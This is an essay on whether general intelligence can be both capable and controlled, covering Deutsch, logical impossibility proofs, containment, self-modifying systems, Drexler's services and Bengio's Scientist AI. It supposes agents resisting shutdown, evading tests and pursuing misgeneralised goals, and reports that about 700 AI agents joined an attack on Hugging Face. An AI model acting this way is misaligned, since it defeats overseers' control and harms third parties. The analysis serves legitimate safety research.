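*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025; senior author Hector Zenil) argues that mathematical logic rules out fully aligning a general intelligence. It recommends cultivating competing systems with different, partly human-friendly goals, so that they restrain each other and no single system can dominate. People could then side with whichever systems were friendliest.

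To support this, they calculate that the probability of every system turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of systems grows. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten would is one in ten billion. However, the chance that at least one would is 65%, and people would then be relying on the rest to stop it.

The systems may not be independent either, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. If a shared flaw had a 1% chance of making them all harmful, adding more systems could not reduce the risk below 1%. The systems might also work together. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

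Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and Grok, debate questions such as how to stop people exploiting the Earth's resources. A human participant or a deliberately subversive model tried to change their opinions. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, behaved more diversely than proprietary models, probably because of the proprietary models' safeguards. The experiment shows that chatbots can differ in a debate, but it doesn't show that one AI system can prevent another from doing harm.

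### Subgoals and final goals

Minai accepts that a person may set an agent's ultimate goal and leave the agent to work out the subgoals. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten waiting times. The agent might begin with the appointment system, find that the delay is in discharging patients, and work on that instead. It needs a lot of freedom to choose its methods, but it doesn't need freedom to decide that waiting times no longer matter. The orthogonality thesis, which *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any final goal.

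Deutsch could answer that intelligent people don't treat their goals this way. The agent might discover that the quickest way to shorten the queue is to turn sick people away. Anyone who understood the situation would see that the stated goal was a poor one, and an agent that couldn't consider this would be less intelligent for it. This is a good reason to let the agent criticise its final goal, but a weaker reason to let it replace the goal on its own, because it could report the problem and let the hospital decide. Leaving final goals to people can still have drawbacks, since waiting for an answer takes time and the hospital may decide badly.

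Fixing an agent's final goal does not guarantee control either. *Large Language Model Alignment* also describes the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals may adopt some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. The hospital's agent cannot shorten waiting times once it is switched off, so it might resist shutdown in order to pursue the goal the hospital gave it. An agent can therefore become hard to control without choosing a goal of its own, and an agent that did choose its own goals might still stop when asked.

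### Considering an idea and acting on it

Deutsch's premises concern what a mind can consider. A crime novelist can plan a murder in detail without committing one, and a general intelligence could likewise explore any idea while people limited what it did. Deutsch accepts some limits on action, such as courts fining a criminal AGI and so reducing its access to physical resources, as they do with people. But he rejects imposing a stream of rewards and punishments that dominates the program's decisions, or a barrier that stops it from having certain thoughts.

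Like the argument from error, Deutsch's argument therefore counts more against training that discourages certain ideas than against a filter that blocks certain actions. For example, a model that learned to avoid every mention of poisons might become worse at treating poisoning.

Deutsch's argument applies least to an off switch, because stopping a program does not restrict what it can think while it runs. He would object to the switch on the grounds of a person's rights. In the Sana interview, he said that the first thing an AGI would own is the computer it runs on, so a company could not simply turn it off. This objection gives no reason to think that a program with an off switch would be less intelligent.

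### Testable objectives and the results of 2026

Minai builds autonomy into his definition of general intelligence, so no obedient machine could count against his view. Deutsch's usage has a similar effect. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". By contrast, Jha and colleagues describe a minimal concept on which it makes sense to call a system intelligent only insofar as people can use it to get tasks done, which would make disobedience a defect in its intelligence. None of these definitions determines how well an obedient system can perform. To show that general intelligence requires autonomy in fact, and not just by definition, defenders of the view have to name something that systems trained towards set objectives cannot do.

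Deutsch comes close to this view when he writes that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He says this technique is useful for other purposes but will not produce general intelligence. Developers have kept using it, and three results from 2026 show how much progress they have made with it.

- **Hard mathematics problems.** When the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.
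- **Unfamiliar games.** ARC-AGI-3 places a player in games without instructions, so that the player has to work out what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.
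- **Open problems.** According to The Next Web, the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

Of these, FrontierMath challenges Deutsch's view the least. People chose the problems and already knew the answers, so it resembles mental arithmetic at a much higher level. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to his gardener, because the player has to guess the objective and revise the guess. But the player still only has to discover a goal that the designers set.

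The open problems are harder for Deutsch to dismiss. In Naval's interview *Deutsch Files III*, he says that mathematicians create knowledge by conjecture, as physicists and psychologists do. If a model produces a correct new proof, it seems to have added to that knowledge. On Deutsch's account, some process of conjecture and criticism must have produced the proof, and that process might have happened inside a program that developers trained on checkable answers. He could reply that a proof is not yet an explanation, since it can establish that a theorem is true without making clear why it matters. That reply has some force, but it will be weaker if mathematicians find new and useful ideas in the proofs.

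Deutsch's more direct reply is that solving a problem someone else has set is not thinking in his sense, however hard the problem. A reader cannot tell from a proof who chose the problem or why. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test for a future model, GPT-8. The model would have to solve quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

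No result from 2026 passes that test. But by accepting it, Deutsch allowed that a successor to today's language models might be a general intelligence. Unless OpenAI changes its methods, it will have trained that successor towards testable objectives, a technique he said would have to be abandoned. In the Sana interview he gave a different criterion: the sign of progress would be a theory that explains what general intelligence is, and it would not be "in the machine". On that criterion, no achievement by a model could count as a sign of progress, because the evidence would have to come from the people who built it.

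An obedient machine could also pass the test. A laboratory could instruct a model to find an important problem in physics and solve it. The model would have to judge which problems were worth solving, and could explain its choice, but it would be choosing because someone had asked it to. Deutsch would still want to know whether it could have refused. The ability to refuse matters to whether the model is a person in his sense, but it is not obvious how it would help the model do physics.

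## The view that logic rules out a trusted system of general ability

Deutsch and Minai rely on accounts of what thinking is, which a critic can reject more easily than a theorem. Several researchers have used mathematical logic to argue that no system of general ability can also be accurate and trusted, or that nobody can verify that such a system is safe. Most of their proofs describe a program that runs an AI system on a question about the program itself, then acts so that the system's answer is false.

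### A program that contradicts its judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. The system receives a question and either answers it or abstains. They define the properties as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
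- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct answer to a question, the system has at least some chance of answering it too.

Trust is an attitude people have toward a system, so it doesn't always match the system's accuracy. An accurate system may go untrusted because nobody has the tools to establish its accuracy, and people may trust an inaccurate one because their tests missed its mistakes.

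The proof uses questions about whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops, or runs forever. Call the AI system S, and suppose that S always responds in the end. Someone writes a program, G, with two steps:

1. Run S on the question "Does G halt?"
2. If S answers that G halts, loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

If S answered that G halts, G would loop forever, and if S answered that G does not halt, G would halt. Either answer would be wrong, so an accurate system must abstain. But G also halts when S abstains, so the correct answer is that G halts, and S can never give it.

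If Maria trusts S, she can follow the argument in the last paragraph and conclude that G halts. She then has a short proof that answers a question S cannot answer correctly, so by the definition above S does not have human-level reasoning. S could follow the argument too, and might print "if I am accurate, G halts", but if it gave "G halts" as its answer, G would loop. Retraining S to handle G does not solve the problem, because someone can write a new program about the retrained system.

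Maria's proof assumes that S is accurate. If S is inaccurate and answers that G halts, then G loops and her conclusion is false.

The full proof does not assume that S always responds. It also covers systems that answer partly at random, which would lose their accuracy if they gave the right answer even occasionally. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning a sequence of moves and finding a route through a network, because each step of a running program can be treated as a move from one state to the next.

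Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version of G with a time limit, so their argument applies to real computers, which cannot run forever. Suppose the question is whether a program halts within 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The new program runs S on this question about itself, stops at once if S answers "no", and otherwise loops. If S answered "no" within a minute, the program would stop long before the limit, making the answer wrong. An accurate S must therefore abstain unless it spends nearly the whole 32 years on the question. Maria can prove in a few lines that the program will not halt in time.

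Never being wrong is a severe standard, so a second version of the argument covers systems that give each answer with some probability. Such a system counts as calibrated if the probability that it answers "halts" is within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts, since the program may also make random choices. The program runs S on itself many times, estimates how often S answers "halts", and does the opposite of whatever S answers more than half the time. If S answers "halts" 80% of the time, the program almost always loops. If S answers "halts" 30% of the time, the program almost always halts. Both figures are off by far more than 0.25. S can stay calibrated only by never answering "halts", and in that case the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

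Panigrahy and Sharan require the probabilities to match on every program. Calibration usually means something weaker. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance, even if some individual forecasts are poor. By that standard, a system that misjudged this one program could still be well calibrated over a million questions.

### The same proof applied to people

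Proofs of this kind go back to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. The philosopher John Lucas and later Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of such statements, and that human minds can therefore do something no machine can. The main objection, as Panigrahy and Sharan summarise it, is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Their own argument compares people only with a system that is accurate and that those people trust, and does not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

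Even so, Maria's advantage over S does not come from being human. Suppose a program displays the question "Will this program halt?" to Maria and gives her a minute to reply. If she types "yes", it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. If Maria never makes mistakes, she cannot type "yes", so her colleague Tom, who trusts her, can see that the program will stop. By the definition above, Maria does not have human-level reasoning. A second AI system could likewise give the answer about G that S cannot. The theorem distinguishes the one answering from everyone else, whether the one answering is a person or a machine.

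The proof does establish strict incompatibility, but a system could come extremely close to being accurate, trusted and generally able. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Even on the question about G, little is lost, because anyone who trusts S can work out the answer from the fact that S must abstain.

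They add, more speculatively, that such questions may come up in practice once systems have general abilities. For example, a company might ask a model to write software that calls the same model, and then to review that software. The company could avoid this particular difficulty by using a different reviewer.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

G looks contrived, but Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, find a similar problem in simple arithmetic. Much like Turing in 1947, they conclude that human-like intelligence comes with human-like fallibility.

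In their example, a patient called Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments. The first delivers 1/10 per second and the second delivers 1/2 per second. To finish soonest, she should use only the second, which takes 2 seconds, because the first would take 10. If the first were faster, she should use only that one. If the two rates were exactly equal, she could divide the time between them however she liked.

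The difficulty arises because a question can describe the same rate in many ways, such as 1/2, 0.5 or 0.4999…. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a question describe a rate with a computer program that calculates it to any accuracy. Given a whole number n, the program prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the true rate, so entering 10 gives the rate to within about a thousandth. A system reasons consistently if it never answers a problem correctly in one wording and wrongly in an equivalent one.

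Suppose both programs have printed 0.5 at every accuracy the system has tried. The rates may be equal, or they may differ in a later digit. Jen should use only the treatment with the higher rate, even if the difference is one part in a trillion, so a tiny change in either rate can switch the best plan from using only one treatment to using only the other. The system can always calculate more digits, but if the rates are equal it will never find a difference. A system that has to answer must therefore stop at some point and guess.

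The system might do better by reading the programs instead of just running them, but someone can defeat this with the trick used in G. In a simplified version, the program for the second rate contains a copy of the system and prints 0.5 while the copy works on the question. If the copy's plan relies on the second treatment, the program makes the second rate slightly lower than the first. Otherwise it makes the second rate slightly higher, so the plan is wrong in both cases. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write questions on which a given system fails. In the programming language MATLAB, such a question need be no more than 3,300 characters longer than the system's code.

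The paradox has five parts:

1. For some collections of problems, including this one, a specialised system can always answer correctly if each problem comes in only one wording. It could memorise the wording that describes equal rates, for example, and calculate digits for every other question until a difference appeared. If it met equal rates in an unfamiliar wording, it would run forever.
2. A system that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.
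3. No checker that always answers can detect all of these mistakes, even with access to a correct solution. If the system's plan uses the first treatment and the known solution uses the second, the system may still be right, because the rates may be equal. A checker that makes random choices cannot have a better than even chance of being right on every question.
4. A system can sometimes give a correct answer that it cannot explain, where an explanation means a proof from the standard axioms of mathematics.
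5. A trustworthy system that can say "I don't know" exists. The user sets a time limit, and within it the system either gives a correct answer with a proof or gives up. If the rates differ, it will answer whenever the limit is long enough. If they are equal, it will always give up.

An answer can be correct and have no proof. Suppose the program for the second rate searches through all possible proofs from the standard axioms. If it finds a proof that some plan is best, it changes the rate slightly so that the plan is wrong. If the axioms prove only true statements, the search never succeeds. The rates then stay equal, and every plan that adds up to 2 seconds is correct, but none can be proved correct from the axioms. A mathematician who relied on the same axioms could not prove one correct either. If she also assumed that the axioms prove only true statements, she could conclude that the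 rates are equal, but a machine could make the same assumption.

A specialised system can solve each of these problems, and mistakes become unavoidable only when a system must also handle every equivalent wording. Bastounis and colleagues stress that this differs from the familiar point that computers cannot solve every problem. The problems are strictly easier than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts.

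Bastounis and colleagues argue that any general intelligence must accept questions of unlimited length, because people can. Someone with a scrollbar can find the last digit of 000…01 however many zeros there are, so a machine with a fixed limit on length would fail a suitably designed Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. But people can answer that question only because it is easy. A doctor faced with millions of characters of code specifying a treatment rate would give up and say so, and a machine that imitated her could do the same. Bastounis and colleagues recommend this themselves. Their theorem counts against a machine that must always answer, a requirement that human intelligence does not meet either.

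The recommendation has a drawback. A system cannot always tell in advance which questions it will never answer, so it has to try and give up when its time runs out. A system that gives up after one minute will abstain on some questions it would have answered in two minutes.

Their claim that an artificial general intelligence cannot be "almost sure" also needs care. They show that if a randomised checker had a better than even chance of being right on each question in a collection, a programmer could turn it into a checker that was always right on that collection. One way is to calculate its answer under every sequence of random choices and take the majority. The result means only that a checker cannot have a 95% chance of being right on every possible question. It does not rule out a checker that correctly answers 95% of the questions people actually ask.

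The example also depends on what counts as a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues measure how far the proposed treatment times are from those in a best plan, and allow an error of 0.1. But if the second rate is higher by 10⁻¹², using only the first treatment delays Jen by about four trillionths of a second. A hospital that wanted a plan within a thousandth of a second of the shortest could calculate both rates to five decimal places and choose whichever looked faster, without ever abstaining.

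They also tried versions of the example on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 2024. Each chatbot solved one case and got another wrong. The errors show that these chatbots were unreliable, but not that the theorem was the reason, because the theorem concerns mistakes that would remain however good a chatbot became.

### Rice's theorem and the detection of harm

People who oversee AI usually care more about what a program does than about whether it halts. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, no program can always tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as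 having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

The proof starts from Turing's result that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. G shows why, because a checker that could not abstain would have to classify G as halting or not halting, and either answer would be wrong.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker and wanted to know whether a program X halts. They could write a new program that runs X in isolation and does something harmful if X finishes. The new program does harm if and only if X halts, so checking it for harm would also determine whether X halts. No program can determine that in every case, so no perfect harm checker can exist. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend their theorem to harm. For any accurate harm checker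 that may abstain, there is a harmless program that the checker cannot pass as harmless but that people who trust the checker can prove harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They define containing it as stopping it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and letting it act otherwise. They assume such a machine could run any program. Judging whether it will do harm is then at least as hard as judging every program, so they conclude that containment in this sense is impossible.

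The conclusion depends on requiring that the control allow every harmless action. A control that blocked every action it could not prove harmless would sometimes block harmless ones, but it would allow no harmful actions as long as its proofs were sound. The theorem does not rule out such a control. It also does not rule out an off switch, because a switch works without predicting anything, although the harm may occur before anyone presses it.

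Alfonseca and colleagues consider, and reject, the idea that designers of a superintelligence could restrict themselves to programs they can verify. Engineers already do this in safety-critical work such as train scheduling, using formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. But a machine that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have powerful sensors and take the state of the whole world as its input, and Alfonseca and colleagues think verifying it is far beyond the available techniques. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about present methods and does not follow from the theorem.

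### The reply that designers choose their program

Rice's theorem is about a checker that has to judge every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* points out that people can still judge some particular programs. For example, a program that only prints "hello" is clearly harmless. An aircraft engineer does not need a method for deciding whether any possible heap of metal would fly, because she can choose a design that she can show will fly and discard those she cannot analyse. A software designer can likewise write a program together with a proof of its safety. This is the logical basis for Stuart Russell's reply that people can choose how to design a highly intelligent machine and do not have to take it as given.

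Even tiny programs can be very hard to judge when somebody else has chosen them. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting, given a fixed number of internal states. The best candidate with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever halt. Mathematicians have since settled the five-state case, but it took decades of work, even though these machines are far simpler than a phone app. Their success is consistent with the theorem, which allows people to settle any number of particular cases.

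The reply removes Rice's theorem as an obstacle in principle, but it does not show that a highly capable program with a proof of safety exists, or that anyone could find it. It also describes current practice poorly, because developers of language models choose a training method rather than writing the weights directly. A developer who trains a model and then asks whether it is safe is in some ways closer to the person studying busy beavers than to the aircraft engineer. A proof would also need a mathematical definition of harm, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that safety objectives for complex tasks can be hard to specify formally.

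*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* raises a separate objection to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had argued from Rice's theorem that people might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. It argues that intelligence depends on speed as well as on outputs. If ChatGPT took a year to reply to every message, people would think it less intelligent, even if its replies were just as good. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on outputs alone, and a property that requires speed does not, because every program has slower versions that give the same outputs.

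This objection assumes that a machine must respond within some time limit to count as intelligent, which the paper calls a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not follow that people can always recognise intelligence. For example, no program can decide in all cases whether a program has a given number of internal states and halts on every input, even though Rice's theorem does not cover this property either, because it depends partly on how the program is built. The paper concludes only that the question about intelligence remains open.

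The objection helps less with detecting harm, because a program that poisons a water supply is harmful whether it takes a second or a day. A time limit helps more because it makes the question decidable. Someone can check whether a program gives a harmful command in its first million steps on a particular input by running it in isolation for that many steps. However, the check may take about as long as the program itself, and there may be far too many inputs to test them all.

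### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle verify a single fixed, finite system by checking every case, but he points out that this can be infeasible in practice. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his estimate, too many for any computer to check.

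His main argument starts from his expectation that a general intelligence will rewrite its own code, so a proof that today's version is safe may not hold for tomorrow's. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version into the next, and suppose that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, keeping the same safety status under Φ is then a property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and he classes such systems as narrow.

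That inference does not follow. Suppose a program prints a number and replaces itself each day with a program that prints the next number. It never stops changing, but anyone can prove that it will always print a number. The same Φ might ruin other programs, and there may be no general method for telling which ones, but the proof about this program still holds. The theorem shows only that no single method can certify every changing system, which still allows some of them to be certified.

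His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of generality, as Minai's did. He requires a general system to be capable of open-ended self-modification, so a language model with fixed weights would count as narrow even if it outperformed people at every intellectual task.

Gumbau Mezquita also discusses ways to contain a system that changes, and these show more clearly what might be sacrificed for safety. Designers can limit Φ to a small set of permitted changes. His theorem may then no longer apply, but the system can't improve itself as much. They can require the system to supply a proof of safety before it acts, but this rules out safe actions whose proofs are too long to find or check. Or, as with Minai's robot, they can verify each new version before it runs, which makes the system unavailable during verification. These look like frontier trade-offs. Their size depends on how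 many useful changes lack a short proof and how long verification takes, and the theorem gives no estimate of either.

He reports a rival proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to build only machines that are certain to halt. He answers that people could then check any one finite machine, but that no algorithm can establish a safety property for all possible finite machines at once. A developer who releases one version at a time needs to check only the version she is about to release, which is possible in principle but may take too long.

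Researchers also hope to have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weak supervisor would miss some unsafe behaviour, while a supervisor as capable as the system would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end. This argument holds only if the supervisor has to predict everything the system might do. A simple checker can sometimes work without such predictions. Lean, for example, can verify a proof from a far more capable model. But few actions outside mathematics and software come with a proof.

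### The price of abstention and small error rates

A checker that abstains can be useful even though it is imperfect. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 990 are harmless. A cautious checker proves that 900 are harmless and blocks the other 100, which include all 10 harmful actions and 90 harmless ones. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can get every possible case right, but it does not imply that a checker must block 90 harmless actions a day. With a better checker or a more predictable agent, the number might be one a day, or none for years.

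People can also accept a small risk of error instead of requiring a proof. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 cases at random from real use and the system handles all of them safely. If its failure rate were 0.1% or higher, this result would happen less than 5% of the time. The developer therefore has good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, without solving any undecidable problem.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that for any finite set of tests there is a system that passes all of them and fails elsewhere, and that this remains true if the developer adds tests each time the system changes. He concedes that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident. The objection is more serious if a system can recognise when people are testing it, or if it later meets situations unlike the tests. It also takes many tests to establish a low error rate. A system that takes a million actions a day with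 a failure rate of 0.1% fails a thousand times a day. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to get equally good evidence of a rate below one in a million.

Abstention works best when doing nothing is safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, and a checker can block a payment until someone reviews it. But a self-driving car that cannot tell whether the shape ahead is a child or a plastic bag still has to brake or keep going. Its designers can choose a cautious default, such as braking gently, though even that can be dangerous if a lorry is close behind. When no default is safe, the car has to guess, as a human driver would.

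## The view that intelligence and control are compatible

The logical results do not rule out a capable system that its designers can also control, and several researchers have described what one might look like. Their argument starts from the orthogonality thesis.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in 2012, claims only that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program searches just as far ahead but tries to lose. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to represent a complicated goal.

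If the thesis holds for general intelligence, a machine could be brilliant and still have the final goal of helping people within limits they set. Deutsch would reject this, because he thinks a mind revises its goals as it revises its other ideas. The chess program doesn't show whether he is right, because it has no ideas about its goal that it could revise.

Even if the thesis is true, it does not guarantee that anyone will build a helpful machine. It also allows for a highly intelligent machine with a harmful goal, and it does not predict which goal a training method will produce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes two ways a system can get the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers state a goal that the system can satisfy to the letter while defeating its purpose, as people do with loopholes in the law. In goal misgeneralisation,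 the stated goal is right, but the system learns a different one that happened to match it in training. For example, a delivery robot trained only in buildings with the post room at the end of the corridor might learn to go to the end of the corridor rather than to the post room, and no test in those buildings would reveal the difference.

Harmless final goals can also lead to dangerous subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Drexler (2019) answers in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the orthogonality thesis limits this danger. If intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, it can be combined with goals that are narrow and quickly completed. A system that has to translate one page in the next minute gains nothing from staying switched on next week.

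### Drexler's services

Drexler builds on this answer. He starts from how AI systems come about, whereas many writers picture a superintelligence as a single mind that pursues its own aims and improves itself. People develop AI systems through research, and each system performs tasks for its users. As AI automates more of that research, developing new systems becomes a service too. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection of services, because for almost any task it would include a service that could perform the task or one that could create such a service.

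Suppose a hospital wants fewer infections. One service could analyse its records, a second could propose changes to the ventilation, and a third could simulate those changes. If no existing system could simulate airflow well enough, a development service could train one. The hospital sets the goal, and the reasoning is spread across the services. Staff can intervene when they choose the tasks, test the systems, compare the proposals and decide what to install. Models trained to predict what people would approve of could help fill in the details.

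Each service might still be an opaque neural network, but Drexler argues that people can control it from outside by restricting the information and resources it receives. A system that designs a hospital's ventilation, for example, cannot spend the hospital's money if it has no access to the accounts. A service with a narrow task can also have broad knowledge. A translation system benefits from knowing a great deal about the world but can be limited to translating.

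Drexler also expected that developers would best achieve broad capabilities by combining specialised ones. Since then, single language models have become able to translate, write code and analyse records. This weakens his forecast more than his safety proposal, because a company can still give a general model separate, limited tasks. The proposal allows agents as one kind of product among others, and Drexler acknowledges that advanced services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

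### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build general intelligence without agency. He and his colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have very little ability to act on the world and would not pursue goals.

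It has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The world model weighs each theory by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length) · P(data | theory)

A theory's length here is the number of bits needed to write it down, and a theory gets more weight if it is short and makes the observed data likely. The inference machine then takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories about a drug have equal weight, and one puts the chance of a serious side effect at 2% while the other puts it at 40%. The machine should output 21%. An ordinary neural network might have learned only the first theory and output 2% with high confidence.

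People ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. In research, the system would propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between its theories, and scientists would carry them out. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because they consist of statements about causes and effects. Averaging over the theories would still rely on a neural network that people might not fully understand, much as a physicist knows the equations for flowing water but judges a splash by intuition.

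In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop the idea. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument for its safety, which rests on two features of the training:

- **Claims are kept apart from facts.** If an author writes that a drug is safe, the training data record only that she wrote it. The system then estimates whether the drug is safe as one possible explanation of why she did. It can therefore learn from human text by explaining it, without imitating the people who wrote it.
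- **Training ignores the effects of using a prediction.** If developers rewarded a system whenever its election forecasts came true, it could earn more reward by influencing elections. Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data, so nothing in its training rewards such influence.

When a task calls for action, ordinary program code that people can inspect would use this predictor's forecasts to block dangerous steps. The test compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not, and the system would withhold the answer if the increase exceeded a limit set in advance. If answering raised the chance of harm from 1% to 10%, for example, the odds would rise elevenfold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor in a larger system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would forecast the consequences, but the operator would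 also rely on independent verification and other controls.

The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors that do about equally well on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to understate the danger consistently across many questions. They expect C to be small too, because training never rewards such a pattern.

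These figures are only an illustration, and the small size of C is the more doubtful assumption. Training regularly finds things that are rare among random networks, such as the ability to translate French, because they improve performance on the objective. The theorem avoids this problem by comparing predictors that perform equally well. Training could still favour the dangerous predictors for some other reason, and ruling that out probably requires experiments.

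The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the safety of any agent built on the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. How well such a predictor would compete with other systems depends on further assumptions about its accuracy.

Much of the design does not exist yet. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods for weighing theories only in specialised fields, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems to handle. As an interim step, they proposed training an existing language model to forecast harm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio has said that a system guarding an agent must be at least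 as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If so, LawZero or someone else will eventually have to train such a system at the scale of the leading models.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues against building AGI, which he defines as a system that matches or exceeds top human performance in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. A program that predicts protein shapes can be highly intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car acts autonomously but only on roads, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but depends on a person to guide it. Aguirre would have developers build tools like these and combine them into larger systems that people supervise.

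In his proposal, the tools would do much of the thinking, but their users would set the goals and oversee the work. Governments would cap the computation that companies may use to train and run AI systems. He thinks the caps could be enforced because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers whose systems combined high levels of all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm the systems caused even if they had not been careless. Those who built more limited systems would receive some legal protection.

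Aguirre agrees with part of the case against compatibility, since he thinks nobody could control a superhuman system that had all three properties. But he claims society can have most of the benefits, including faster medical research, without building one. He therefore accepts that there is a trade-off for the most capable systems, and thinks it is worth forgoing those systems to keep control.

The boundary would be hard to enforce because software can make a tool more autonomous. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A law that applied only to the original developer would not cover that user.

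### How oversight can add useful ability

Control may also make a system more useful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity keeps AI from being used for valuable work. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they cannot use a model that nobody can explain. Companies hesitate to use AI where a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can set limits on what the model might do. In science, a model may predict a protein's structure correctly without giving biologists any insight into it.

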